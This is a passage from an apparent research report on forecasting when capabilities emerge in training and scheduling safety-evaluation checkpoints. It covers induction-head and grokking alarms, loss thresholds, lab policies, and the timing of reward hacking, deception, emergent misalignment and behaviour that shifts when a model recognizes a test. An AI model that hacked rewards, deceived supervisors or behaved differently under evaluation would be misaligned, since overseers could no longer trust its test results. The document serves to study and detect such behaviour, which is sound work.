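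The forecast can also change before the alarm goes off. If there has been no alarm by step 6,000, the proportional rule implies that the event is unlikely before about step 6,660. Each further evaluation without an alarm makes the earliest likely step later.

Nobody has explained why the alarm should come at 84% of the way, though Howe hypothesizes that induction has to compete with other learnable patterns for the optimizer's updates. The stretched gap may also conflict with the published batch-size law. If the alarm always came at the same fraction, halving the batch would have delayed induction by a factor of 2.35, whereas the law of Aoyama's team predicts 1.29. The fraction actually ranged from 74% to 90%, so the delay could have been smaller. Still, the difference is large enough to call for a pilot run before using the published batch exponent for models like Howe's.

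Results from public models support the order of events but can't test the factor of 1.19. At step 512 of the Pythia runs, a previous-token head had clearly begun to form but copying was almost absent. Howe saw the same intermediate state in two generations of OLMo. The first had a previous-token score of 0.43 after 8 billion tokens but a copy advantage of only 0.71 nats, below the criterion of 2. The second had a score of 0.22 and no copy advantage after 1 billion tokens, and its first checkpoint with strong copying came at 21 billion. A warning that covers only the last 16% of the wait is of little use if the next measurement comes at twice or 20 times the token count.

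### Grokking alarms that fail under a new recipe

Howe developed these methods on 466 earlier grokking runs, including transformers trained on modular arithmetic and simpler networks trained on images of handwritten digits. Some runs included interventions that changed the time to generalization by up to a factor of about 100. One intervention held the weight norm at a chosen level, which removed the norm's usual connection with generalization.

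The best alarm for ordinary runs combined several measurements, including the weight norm. On held-out image networks, it gave a median warning of 10,400 steps, or 60% of the grokking delay. When Howe applied it to runs with the interventions, it gave no warning, and neither did an alarm based on the weight norm alone. The combined alarm had relied on the norm to avoid false positives, and the interventions had changed the relationship between the norm and grokking.

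A simpler alarm, based only on what the network's internal representations encoded, still gave 4,400 to 16,400 steps of warning. But it was more likely to go off in networks that resembled successful ones but never generalized. Howe got a better balance by combining it with a range of norms in which earlier experiments had shown that generalization was possible. This version gave 12,400 steps of warning under the interventions and missed no events. The range came from an understanding of the mechanism, whereas the thresholds of the alarm that failed came from one set of runs. Thresholds also failed to transfer between arithmetic and images in either direction.

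A long lead time can be misleading, as two further failures show. For one set of arithmetic runs, no alarm could keep false alarms below 5%, because some blocked networks showed more apparent progress than successful ones before generalizing. Another signal, which did not require correct answers, initially gave 34,200 steps of warning. In a follow-up test, it went off in networks that never generalized, and Howe concluded that it had mostly detected the intervention.

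### Independent tests of early warnings

Other researchers have tested grokking alarms on their own networks, with mixed results. Golwala (2026), in *ILDR*, measured how far apart a network places held-out examples with different answers, relative to the spread among those with the same answer. The alarm goes off when this ratio reaches 2.5 times its value at step 3,000. In all eight runs on modular multiplication, it went off before generalization, by an average of 950 steps (standard deviation 250). The step at which the network generalized had a standard deviation of about 470, so the alarm roughly halved the uncertainty.

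Golwala's alarm didn't precede the event by a constant number of steps or a constant proportion. Its lead was 32% on division and 73% on a permutation task. With 40% of the equations in the training set, it came 500 steps too late. Each of these results comes from one run. An alarm based on falling weight norm was late in all eight multiplication runs, by 450 steps on average, although a different threshold would have changed that figure.

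Changing the optimizer settings after the alarm can still shift when a network generalizes. When Golwala cut the weight decay to a tenth as soon as the alarm went off, networks generalized at about step 16,300 on average, compared with 5,600 without the change. A forecast based on an alarm therefore assumes that the rest of the run follows the schedule used to calibrate it. If the learning rate decays sharply soon after the alarm, the forecast could be too early.

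Golwala had no set of networks that never generalize, so the false-alarm rate is unknown. Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026) measured this rate for their own alarm in *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*. They tracked the probabilities that a transformer gave to the correct answers for 100 training examples, and fitted a simple linear model to how these probabilities changed over a short window. The alarm goes off when the linear model's error is more than ten times its usual level in two consecutive windows.

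Among 17 new runs, the alarm detected four of the five that grokked, a median of 1,068 steps in advance. It also went off in six of the 12 that didn't, so most of its alarms were false. A stricter threshold reduced the false-alarm rate from 50% to 25% but detected only two of the five. On another set of seeds, the original rule produced almost no alarms and missed every instance of grokking. Wang and colleagues therefore describe their method as a way to pick out periods worth examining, not as a general predictor of grokking.

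Mehendale and Chopra tested a more specific sign. Networks that solve modular addition represent numbers with repeating waves, and a measure of this periodicity rises before they generalize. The measure also rose in every network that never generalized, so a rise doesn't by itself predict generalization. Another widely discussed sign is a fall in the number of independent directions that a weight matrix uses. This number fell fastest about 900 steps after generalization, so the fall can be used to confirm grokking but not to forecast it.

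### Signals from the gradients

Gradients are convenient for an alarm because the training software already computes them. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (Xu, 2026) tested a measure of how much the order of two batches affects the weights. The program makes a temporary copy of the model and takes one step on batch A, then one on batch B. It repeats this from the same starting weights in the opposite order and measures how far apart the two resulting sets of weights are. If the gradients didn't change as the weights moved, the order would make no difference. The alarm goes off when the difference, scaled by the size of the gradients, reaches ten times its early value and exceeds a fixed minimum.

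Xu tested the alarm on two tasks, translating short commands into sequences of actions and tracking how deeply brackets are nested. Across a wide range of learning rates, it nearly always came before generalization. It was much less informative about the date. These are the three runs of the bracket task at a learning rate of 0.0001:

| Alarm step | Generalization step | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 44,000 | 44 |
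| 9,000 | 32,000 | 3.6 |
| 13,500 | 29,000 | 2.1 |

The earliest alarm came in the run that generalized last. Xu reports a close fit between the lead time and the step at which a run generalizes, with an R² of 0.990 on the command task. But the lead time is the generalization step minus the alarm step. If the alarm always comes early, the lead time nearly equals the generalization step, and the two will fit closely even if the alarm step is no use for predicting when a run will generalize. The fitted formula also gives a lead time of about 140,000 steps for the slowest run, which generalized at step 115,000, so the alarm would have had to come before training began.

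The false-alarm rate is also uncertain. Xu counts no false positives because none of the six control networks generalized, but an alarm in any of those networks would have been a false positive. In Xu's earlier arithmetic experiments, the measure rose 30- to 50-fold in networks that never generalized, well above the tenfold rise that is one part of the rule.

Golwala tested a different gradient signal, the size of the average gradient over roughly the last 100 steps. In three of the eight multiplication runs, the alarm went off about 2,000 steps before generalization, but it did so at the first measurement after the baseline at step 3,000. In the other five, it went off 300 to 6,500 steps after generalization.

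None of these studies tested the gradient noise scale itself as an alarm. McCandlish and colleagues showed that the noise scale usually grows during training and depends on the learning rate, so ordinary progress or a scheduled change in learning rate could look like a warning. A team that already records the noise scale could check whether it changes distinctively before an event, but the check would need blocked runs with the same learning-rate schedule.

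## Extending the forecast to safety-relevant capabilities

Evaluators most want to predict when capabilities such as breaking into computer systems, deceiving a supervisor and reward hacking will appear during training. The laws for induction heads and grokking don't cover these capabilities. Researchers fitted those laws to a copying mechanism and to arithmetic tables, in networks small enough to train dozens of times. To fit a similar law for skilled hacking, a team would need pilot runs at several batch sizes and learning rates in which the model acquires the skill. A 50-million-weight model won't learn skilled hacking at any optimizer setting, so each pilot would have to be a large run.

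Even with such pilots, a single exponent might not describe the results, because hacking combines many skills. Suppose it requires knowledge of software flaws, which the model acquires after 40 billion tokens at any batch size, and long-range planning, which it learns after 30,000 steps at any batch size. At 1 million tokens per step, the model acquires the knowledge last, at step 40,000. At 4 million tokens per step, it has the knowledge by step 10,000 but can't hack until it learns to plan at step 30,000. A forecast based on smaller batches, where the number of steps needed is inversely proportional to batch size, would predict hacking at step 10,000, which is 20,000 steps too early.

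Deception is also hard to forecast because a test of it measures what a model does in one situation. The score can jump when the model starts to recognize the test, even if its ability to deceive hasn't changed. Reward hacking needs a reward to exploit, so it mostly arises in reinforcement learning, where a model trains on a score for each attempt at a task. But the batch-size laws describe pretraining, the earlier stage in which the model learns to predict text.

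### The route through loss

An indirect forecast would first predict the loss at each step from the optimizer settings, then use the loss to predict the capability. If hacking appeared whenever the loss fell below a known value, a team could use the predicted loss curve to find the step at which hacking would appear. Loss is much easier to forecast than hacking because teams can measure it in every model, including the smallest pilot.

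The best early support for this idea came from Du and colleagues in 2024, who trained more than 30 models on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and tested them on 12 sets of questions. Models with the same loss got about the same scores, regardless of their size or how much text they were trained on. On eight of the tests, scores rose steadily as the loss fell. The other four, which covered exam questions and mathematical word problems in both languages, were harder, and all had the loss threshold of about 2.2 already described for MMLU.

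Du and colleagues could identify the threshold of 2.2 only because some of their models got below it. They also trained 28 smaller models on 33 to 500 billion tokens each, and none of them clearly beat chance on the four hard tests. A team with only those models couldn't have located the threshold or known that one existed. The same problem applies to any dangerous capability that no earlier model has shown.

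The experiments varied model size and the amount of data, so they don't show whether changing the batch size or learning rate alone moves the threshold. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, cite later evidence that it may not. The later work found that models with the same loss had the same capabilities despite different optimizer settings, architectures and tokenizers, as long as the pretraining data stayed the same. A forecaster who changes only the batch size may therefore be able to keep using the same threshold.

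### How often loss predicts a task

The link from loss to capability is much weaker across tasks and datasets. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025), a meta-analysis of earlier experiments, found that only 18 of 46 tasks (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell. Some of the other 28 got worse or changed direction, while others showed no clear trend or jumped in a way that would be hard to extrapolate.

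The text used to measure the loss also matters. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, models trained on the RedPajama corpus did better than models trained on C4 at the same loss when the loss was measured on C4 text. When it was measured on code, the models trained on C4 did better. On CommonsenseQA, one team's models improved steadily while another's scores went up and down, even though both teams had trained on some of the same corpora. One known difference was the number of answer choices per question.

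*How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) reports that larger models and more data lowered the pretraining loss of models trained on chemical structures, but performance on practical chemistry tasks varied widely. It recommends testing checkpoints on a small sample of the actual task. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) prove in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* that perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss) can be an unsuitable basis for choosing between transformers.

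These results don't contradict Du and colleagues, who kept the corpus, tokenizer and architecture fixed. But they do mean that a threshold from one developer's models is a poor guide to another developer's training run, and that a threshold for exam questions is little help in predicting when deception will appear.

### When the training recipe changes

In November 2026, OpenAI released data that show how a loss forecast can fail. Pachocki (2026) published the data in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and proposed perplexity as a shared measure for safety standards. The measure is log-perplexity, calculated on text outside the training set. Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that log-perplexity is the same quantity as the training loss.

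In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation organization METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that the loss of 13 models on a fixed sample of OpenAI's code fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. If the loss was 0.89 when the rate changed and a capability was expected at 0.80, the capability would be about four years away at the old rate and about seven months away at the new one.

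Each point in these data is a different model, so the break didn't happen inside a training run. The break matters because a forecast from past runs assumes that the next run will turn computation into lower loss at the old rate. The LessWrong user gw (2026) suggests in *gw's Shortform* that two years of research improvements came into use at once, just as OpenAI began to scale up pretraining again. The chart plots loss against date, so it can't separate the two causes. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training computation on the horizontal axis.

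The exact size of the break is uncertain. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's estimates that the loss fell 4 to 10 times faster after the break, depending on how the trend is fitted. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) raises the concern that the figures may not correct for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. A new tokenizer that splits the same text into 10% fewer tokens would raise a loss of 0.90 per token to 1.00 with no change in how well the model predicts the text.

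In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) measured the effect of the recipe more directly, using smaller models. They combined model recipes and training corpora from different years between 2019 and 2025. Over that period, better corpora cut the computation needed for a given test performance by a factor of 12, and better recipes, including new architectures, optimizers and schedules, cut it by a factor of 3.7. For a fixed model size and batch size, a 3.7-fold reduction would move an event from step 100,000 to about step 27,000. A law fitted to the older recipe would not predict any of this shift, even if the batch size and learning rate were the same.

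According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at a loss of about 0.76. The AI-risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in *Don't Worry About the Vase*, observed that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

### Small errors on a flat curve

Even with a stable recipe and a known threshold, the date can be badly wrong, because the loss falls very slowly late in training. A common formula for the loss after S steps is

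L(S) = E + A/S^κ

where E is the floor that the loss approaches and A and κ are constants fitted to earlier runs. For a small error ΔL in the loss, the relative error in the step is approximately

ΔS/S ≈ ΔL / (κ(L − E))

This error grows as the loss approaches its floor. The table shows how the forecast changes if the true threshold is 0.02 higher or lower than expected. It uses an invented curve with a floor of 1.9 and an exponent κ of 0.3, which reaches a loss of 2.2 at step 5,000.

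| Expected threshold | Forecast step | Threshold 0.02 higher | Threshold 0.02 lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 5,000 | 4,030 | 6,290 |
| 2.0 | 195,000 | 106,000 | 410,000 |

A 1% error in the loss shifts the date of the early event by about a quarter at most, but it can halve or double the date of the late one. Errors of this size are easy to make. In the batch-size experiment by Merrill and colleagues, the three runs ended with losses between 2.543 and 2.551, which look nearly equal. On the invented curve, a gap of 0.008 corresponds to about 9% of the steps at a loss of 2.2 and 27% at a loss of 2.0.

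Poorly tuned pilots can produce much larger errors. Lourie, Cho and colleagues trained small models with randomly chosen optimizer settings. Only 7.9% of the settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss at 4 million weights, and 28.1% did at 134 million. If a token has about four characters, 0.1 bits per character is about 0.28 in the units used here, which is almost the distance between 2.2 and the floor in the example. The team needed to try 256 settings at each size to get an accurate scaling law, and with only four, no law was visible. They also warn that extrapolating the loss to larger models compounds small errors.

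### Capability gains that leave the loss unchanged

Developers measure pretraining loss before reinforcement learning begins, so it can't show what happens during that stage. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, a reply to the OpenAI proposal, Kaplan (2026) agrees that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining but points out that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning.

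Models with similar losses can differ widely in capability. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports Kaplan's comparison of several OpenAI models on a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost identical losses, between 0.902 and 0.904, but scored 127, 142.5 and 149. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, about 0.876, but scored 137. A forecaster who relied on loss would have expected GPT-4.5 to be the most capable of the four.

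In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated the size of this effect in 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. A linear formula predicted each model's capability score from its base model's loss and its release date. At a fixed loss, the score still rose by 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0), about half the rate at which the best open models were improving. The result hardly changed when Ivanov measured the loss on web text instead of code, so the choice of test text can't explain the rise.

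Loss can also fall sharply without a matching change in measured capabilities. Techkoll reports that METR found no break in two capability indices to match the sharp fall in OpenAI's loss in 2026. METR's tentative explanation is that models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens, which the indices allow, and that the loss doesn't measure this difference.

Faisal reports that Kaplan interprets loss as giving a lower bound on capability but no upper bound. If so, the capability would appear no later than the date the loss reaches a given threshold, but later training or better tools could reveal it in a checkpoint from well before then. An evaluator who waits for the loss to reach the threshold may start testing too late.

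### Misalignment during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning means further training on a smaller, more specific dataset. A model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, sometimes starts to behave badly on unrelated questions too, which researchers call emergent misalignment. If this began abruptly after a predictable number of training steps, evaluators could forecast it the same way as the formation of an induction head.

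The evidence for a predictable onset is weak. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that narrow fine-tuning produced misalignment, both when the researchers trained a single adapter (a small set of extra weights) and when they trained all of them. But the effect was highly sensitive to superficial features of the training text. After evening out these features without changing the text's meaning, the researchers could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again.

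They also looked for a sharp change in the models' internal representations that would mark the onset, as 2025 research had reported, but found none that consistently predicted it. The representations drifted back and forth throughout training, whether the model was becoming more or less aligned. An alarm based on this drift would have no reliable threshold, and an onset measured on one dataset might shift if the data were formatted differently.

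Batch size could matter more in fine-tuning than in pretraining because fine-tuning runs are short. One pass through 6,000 examples takes 188 steps at a batch size of 32 and 47 steps at a batch size of 128. Suppose misalignment appears at step 100 in the small-batch run, after 3,200 examples. The large-batch run will show it at step 25 if its timing depends on the number of examples, but will end before it appears if its timing depends on the number of steps. Batch size could therefore determine whether the evaluator sees misalignment at all, and a test at both batch sizes would show which explanation is closer to the truth.

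### Batch size in reinforcement learning

In pretraining, the model can learn something from every token of text, but in reinforcement learning, a model that never succeeds may learn nothing. A common method has the model make several attempts at the same prompt, then makes the better attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely. If every attempt fails, there is no difference between them for the model to learn from.

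If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the share of prompts with at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.001 and n = 16, this is 1 − 0.999¹⁶, or about 1.6%.

| Success probability | 16 attempts | 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.6% | 6.2% |
| 0.01 | 15% | 47% |
| 0.1 | 81% | 99.9% |

A batch of 32 prompts with 16 attempts each contains 512 attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability 0.001, about 60% of such batches contain no success. In a batch of 512 prompts with the same number of attempts each, about eight prompts have a success on average, so the model learns something from almost every step. A larger batch therefore gives the model more chances to discover the behaviour and also makes the gradient more accurate.

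The gradient noise scale also behaves differently. Suppose each attempt earns a reward of 1 or 0, and only successful attempts contribute to the gradient. Let m be the average contribution of a successful attempt and q the average squared length of these contributions. The average gradient is then pm and the average squared length is pq, so the simple noise scale is

B_simple = (pq − p²|m|²) / (p²|m|²) = q/(p|m|²) − 1

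Since q is at least |m|², the noise scale is at least 1/p − 1. This minimum is 999 attempts when the model succeeds once in a thousand and 9 when it succeeds once in ten. In this simple case, the minimum useful batch shrinks as the model improves, whereas in pretraining the noise scale usually grows. The shrinkage isn't universal, since the critical batch size rose as McCandlish and colleagues trained a model to play Dota.

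Reward hacking can depend on a chance discovery. If one attempt in a million finds a flaw in the scoring program, the first discovery takes 122 steps on average with 8,192 attempts per step, and about 1,950 steps with 512. The average number of attempts is the same in both runs, so the average number of steps is inversely proportional to batch size. But the timing in any one run is very uncertain. With 8,192 attempts per step, there is a 5% chance of a discovery within about 6 steps and a 5% chance of none within 366. A better law could not narrow that range, because it comes from chance alone.

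After the discovery, the behaviour still has to spread. A model with a single adjustable number z shows why the spread can look sudden. Let z be the log-odds of success, so that p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Training on the average reward with learning rate η changes z by ηp(1 − p) per step, which gives

dp/dt = ηp²(1 − p)²

When p is small, the improvement per step is proportional to p², so progress is slow at first. With η = 0.1, a success rate that starts at 0.1% takes about 10,100 steps to reach 50%, and it stays below 1% for the first 9,000. An evaluator would see a long plateau followed by a late jump, although the learning process never changes.

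The starting success rate matters as much as the learning rate in this calculation. If the model starts at 0.01% instead of 0.1%, the wait grows from 10,100 to about 100,000 steps. The starting success rate comes from pretraining and fine-tuning, so a forecaster can't calculate it from the optimizer settings of the reinforcement-learning run, but can measure it before the run begins. A few thousand attempts would be enough to distinguish 0.1% from 0.01%, but too few to distinguish one in a million from zero.

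These numbers illustrate the problem but aren't forecasts, because a real model has billions of weights and its attempts change as it learns. The changing attempts also undermine the trade-off curve between steps and data, which relies on runs with different batch sizes following the same path. In reinforcement learning, a model that finds an exploit early then generates training data full of it, while another model trained with the same settings may never find it. To fit a timing law for reward hacking, a team would have to repeat each setting with many seeds and record when the exploit appears and in how many runs it never does.

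### Abilities that a checkpoint has but doesn't show

Test scores at checkpoints show when a model first displays an ability under the test's conditions, but the model may have had the ability for some time. Pythia models, for example, encode whether a subject is singular or plural before this information affects their outputs. Some models that Zhao and colleagues trained scored below chance on exam questions because they hadn't learned the answer format.

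Prompting also changes when a capability appears. Du and colleagues tested mathematical word problems using prompts that contained worked examples with written-out reasoning, so the threshold of 2.2 applies to that kind of prompt. The same model could have a different threshold with a different prompt. Raschka describes pretraining as giving a model knowledge and later training as letting the model use it. If that is right, a pretraining checkpoint can contain most of the knowledge a hacking task requires and still fail every test.

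Tools and repeated attempts also affect measurements of capability. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* describes a speed-up in capability that began as developers used more reinforcement learning and let models generate more text before answering. One index showed no speed-up; it was based on WeirdML V2, a coding test that allows only five submissions and no external tools. Epoch AI suggests that these restrictions may explain the difference. Two evaluators could therefore disagree about when a capability appeared because only one gave the model tools.

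A model can show different failures on longer tasks even when its weights stay the same. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), OpenAI reports that a model trained for long-running tasks showed new kinds of failure during limited internal use. The company's existing tests had missed these failures, and it paused access while it built new tests. Such surprises are likely because longer tasks give rare failures more chances to appear. If a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of taking an unwanted action at each step, the action will appear in about 1% of tasks with 100 steps and 63% of tasks with 10,000. An evaluator who tested earlier checkpoints only on short tasks could wrongly conclude that a later checkpoint had acquired the behaviour.

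The most direct way to look for a hidden ability is to fine-tune a copy of the checkpoint on a small number of examples of the task. If the copy quickly succeeds, the original probably had most of the ability already, although fine-tuning may have taught the copy some of the rest. Running the same procedure on an earlier checkpoint helps to separate existing ability from what fine-tuning taught. If a thousand examples are enough at step 50,000 but not at step 20,000, something relevant changed between those steps, even if both checkpoints fail the test without fine-tuning. For a dangerous capability, the step at which fine-tuning with so few examples first works is more useful to know than the step at which the model first succeeds without it, because anyone with access to the weights could do the same fine-tuning.

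## Fixing evaluation checkpoints before training starts

Every test of a hidden ability needs a saved checkpoint, so AI developers have to decide when to save checkpoints and when to test them. Their published rules for when to evaluate models depend on elapsed time, the amount of computation, the stage of release or measured capability, but none uses a forecast of the training step at which an ability will appear.

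### What triggers an evaluation today

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) schedules risk reports mainly by date. Under version 3.4, in force since July 2026, the company publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. It adds a separate analysis when it releases a model it considers significantly more capable than those it has analysed. It also adds one within 30 days of deciding that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. EU rules set a similar deadline. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI reconsiders its model reports at least every six months and revises them after changes in capability.

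A calendar rule can miss an entire training run. A run of 200,000 steps at 20 seconds per step takes 46 days, so it could start and finish between two reports.

Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy also used computation. From October 2024, the policy required a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements from later training. Effective compute includes gains in efficiency as well as extra computation, so tripling both computation and efficiency is a ninefold increase. The timing rules in the current version don't use a multiple of effective compute. Under its Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024, Google DeepMind similarly aimed to evaluate its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. The framework's 2025 revision calls for regular evaluation of the most powerful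 models.

These multiples are coarse for a single run. If the model and recipe stay the same, four times the compute means four times the tokens, so an event just after step 25,000 could go unnoticed until step 100,000. Compute also doesn't measure all progress. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that advances in reasoning let the company improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run.

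The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) lets developers choose when to run lighter tests during a model's life, but signatories must describe and justify those points. The code's examples include points based on time, training compute, stage of development and user access. A developer could presumably use a forecast training step as well. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers the company's EU obligations, uses legal compute thresholds to determine which models the rules cover, not when to test them during a run.

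OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires sufficient safeguards before deployment for a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold, and during development too for one that reaches "Critical". The company therefore can't wait until training ends to test for a Critical capability. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might meet the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. By then, the company was rewriting the framework and moving safeguards to earlier stages of development, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

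OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal use and external release. The Japanese news article *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) explains that a model has to pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. OpenAI also tests how easy the model is to monitor, both during training and before release, and monitors everything its frontier models generate in research. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* had called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues, which would make the decision to continue a run another trigger for safety review.

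Some of these rules do use forecasts, though on a larger scale than training steps. Anthropic's first policy called for a sixfold buffer of effective compute between a tested model and a dangerous capability. A year later, Anthropic acknowledged that its evaluations in one area weren't designed to establish this buffer, because its techniques couldn't predict it with confidence. It considered the risk minimal while capabilities improved fairly smoothly, but added that "quantitative predictions may become necessary". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists sudden changes in capability with scale among the limitations of its analysis.

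In November, Anthropic decided that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research because of what it expected from future models (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). That forecast was about the pace of progress from one model to the next, so it doesn't help an evaluator choose a checkpoint within a run.

### Choosing the event, the unit and the interval

A schedule based on training steps starts with a named event and a test for it that someone else could apply. For a dangerous capability, the event should be an early sign, such as the first checkpoint at which the model succeeds after fine-tuning on 1,000 examples.

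Checkpoints should be set in the unit that the evaluator thinks controls when a capability appears. According to the trade-off curve between steps and tokens, that unit is tokens for batches well below the critical size and steps for batches far above it. Within a run of a single model, compute gives no information beyond tokens, because the two rise in proportion.

Loss tracks a model's progress across many changes to the training recipe, but nobody knows in advance exactly when it will reach a given value. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that OpenAI's proposal to use perplexity in safety standards does not specify a threshold.

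Calendar dates are a poor way to schedule tests within a run because training can pause. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, 2026. A test scheduled for October 1 would have been run on a model with 11 days less training than planned.

The forecast also needs an interval. Errors in timing laws are roughly proportional to the predicted step, so a forecast of step 1,000 might have an interval of a factor of two either way, from step 500 to step 2,000. The interval should be wider when the planned run is less similar to the runs used to fit the law. For induction heads, a factor of two is more than enough for runs like the small ones used to fit the published law, but the law's forecasts were at least three times too early for the models that Olsson's team trained. A team with a new recipe and no pilot runs should allow a factor of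 three or more.

### Spacing the checkpoints

If each checkpoint comes at r times the step of the one before, covering an interval from step a to step b takes

n = 1 + ln(b/a) / ln r

checkpoints, rounded up. For steps 500 to 2,000 and a ratio of 2^(1/4), or about 1.19, n is 1 + 2/(1/4) = 9. The checkpoints come at steps 500, 595, 707, 841, 1,000, 1,189, 1,414, 1,682 and 2,000. An event just after step 841 will show up in the test at step 1,000, so detection within the interval is at most 19% late if the test is reliable.

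| Ratio between checkpoints | Checkpoints needed | Maximum delay |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 300% |
| 2 | 3 | 100% |
| 2^(1/2) | 5 | 41% |
| 2^(1/4) | 9 | 19% |
| 2^(1/8) | 17 | 9% |

Nine equally spaced checkpoints would be 187.5 steps apart. An event just after step 500 could then be detected up to 37.5% late, while one near the end of the range would be detected at most about 10% late. Spacing checkpoints by a constant ratio gives the smallest maximum percentage delay for a given number of checkpoints.

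Geometric spacing also means that a wider interval needs few extra checkpoints. Extending the interval from a factor of two on either side of the forecast to a factor of three, which covers steps 333 to 3,000, raises the number of checkpoints from nine to 14. Covering steps 100 to 143,000, where a Pythia run ends, takes 43 checkpoints, compared with Pythia's 154.

A team that can afford 43 evaluations therefore hardly needs a forecast. The forecast is more valuable when each evaluation is expensive, for example because experts spend days trying to get a model to break into a computer system. Saving a checkpoint is usually much cheaper than testing it. At two bytes per weight, a model with 70 billion weights is 140 gigabytes, so 43 copies need about 6 terabytes. The team could save all 43, test the nine inside the forecast interval during the run, and keep the others in case the forecast is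 wrong.

A constant ratio between checkpoint steps produces long gaps late in a run. At step 100,000, a 19% gap is about 19,000 steps, or more than four days at 20 seconds per step. A team that doesn't want to train for that long with an undetected dangerous capability can also set a maximum gap. With a maximum of 2,000 steps, checkpoints are evenly spaced after about step 10,600.

### Deciding what would add a test

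Before the run, the team should also decide which results will lead to extra tests. For example, if a score gets halfway to the criterion, the team could halve the remaining gaps between tests. If a precursor sets off an alarm at step 900, the team could add tests between steps 1,000 and 1,220, provided pilots had confirmed the proportional rule from Howe's small models.

The table shows an example of a written plan for an invented run with 4 million tokens per step, in which the capability is forecast to appear at 200 billion tokens. The interval runs from two-thirds of the forecast to 1.5 times the forecast.

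| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event | After fine-tuning on 1,000 fixed examples, the model solves at least half of the test tasks |
| Test | 500 tasks, with the prompts, tools and number of attempts attached |
| Forecast | 200 billion tokens (step 50,000), interval 133 to 300 billion |
| Checkpoints | 133, 157, 184, 217, 255 and 300 billion tokens |
| Planned recipe | Batch size, context length, learning-rate schedule and data mixture for the whole run |
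| Extra tests | Halve the remaining gaps if the model solves a quarter of the tasks |
| If nothing happens | Double the token count between later tests, and test the final model |
| Changes | Recalculate before any change of recipe takes effect, and keep the old version |

The team should give a dated copy of the checkpoint plan to someone outside the training group before the first step. Otherwise nobody can tell later whether the plan came before the results.

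### When the batch size doubles

Suppose this team doubles the batch to 8 million tokens per step at step 20,000. The model has trained on 80 billion tokens by then. The remaining 120 billion take 15,000 steps instead of 30,000, so the 200-billion-token mark moves from step 50,000 to step 35,000. If the plan had listed only step numbers, the team would test the model at step 50,000, after 320 billion tokens.

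The new forecast is step 35,000 if the event depends only on tokens, and still step 50,000 if it depends only on steps. The trade-off curve between steps and data puts it between the two. With a constant critical batch size of 4 million tokens and a well-tuned learning rate, each step before the change makes half as much progress as a step with a perfect gradient, and each step after it makes two-thirds as much. The planned 50,000 steps were equivalent to 25,000 perfect-gradient steps. The first 20,000 steps provide the equivalent of 10,000, and providing the remaining 15,000 takes 22,500 more steps, so the event comes at step 42,500, after 260 billion tokens.

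The interval also widens, because its early end, 133 billion tokens, now falls at about step 26,700, while its late end stays at step 75,000 if only steps matter. Covering this range with a maximum delay of 19% takes seven checkpoints, at about steps 26,700, 31,700, 37,600, 44,700, 53,100, 63,100 and 75,000. The team therefore needs only one more test than the original six to allow for both possibilities, that steps control the event or that tokens do.

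Doubling the batch size also shortens the run. With a budget of 800 billion tokens, the run ends at step 110,000 instead of step 200,000, so a final safety test scheduled for step 120,000 would never take place.

### How schedules fail

A change of batch size is easy to spot because the token count no longer matches the plan. Other failures leave different traces.

| Failure | How it shows | Response |
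|---|---|---|
| Batch warmup missing from the plan | Step numbers match the plan but token counts don't | Recalculate the interval in both units |
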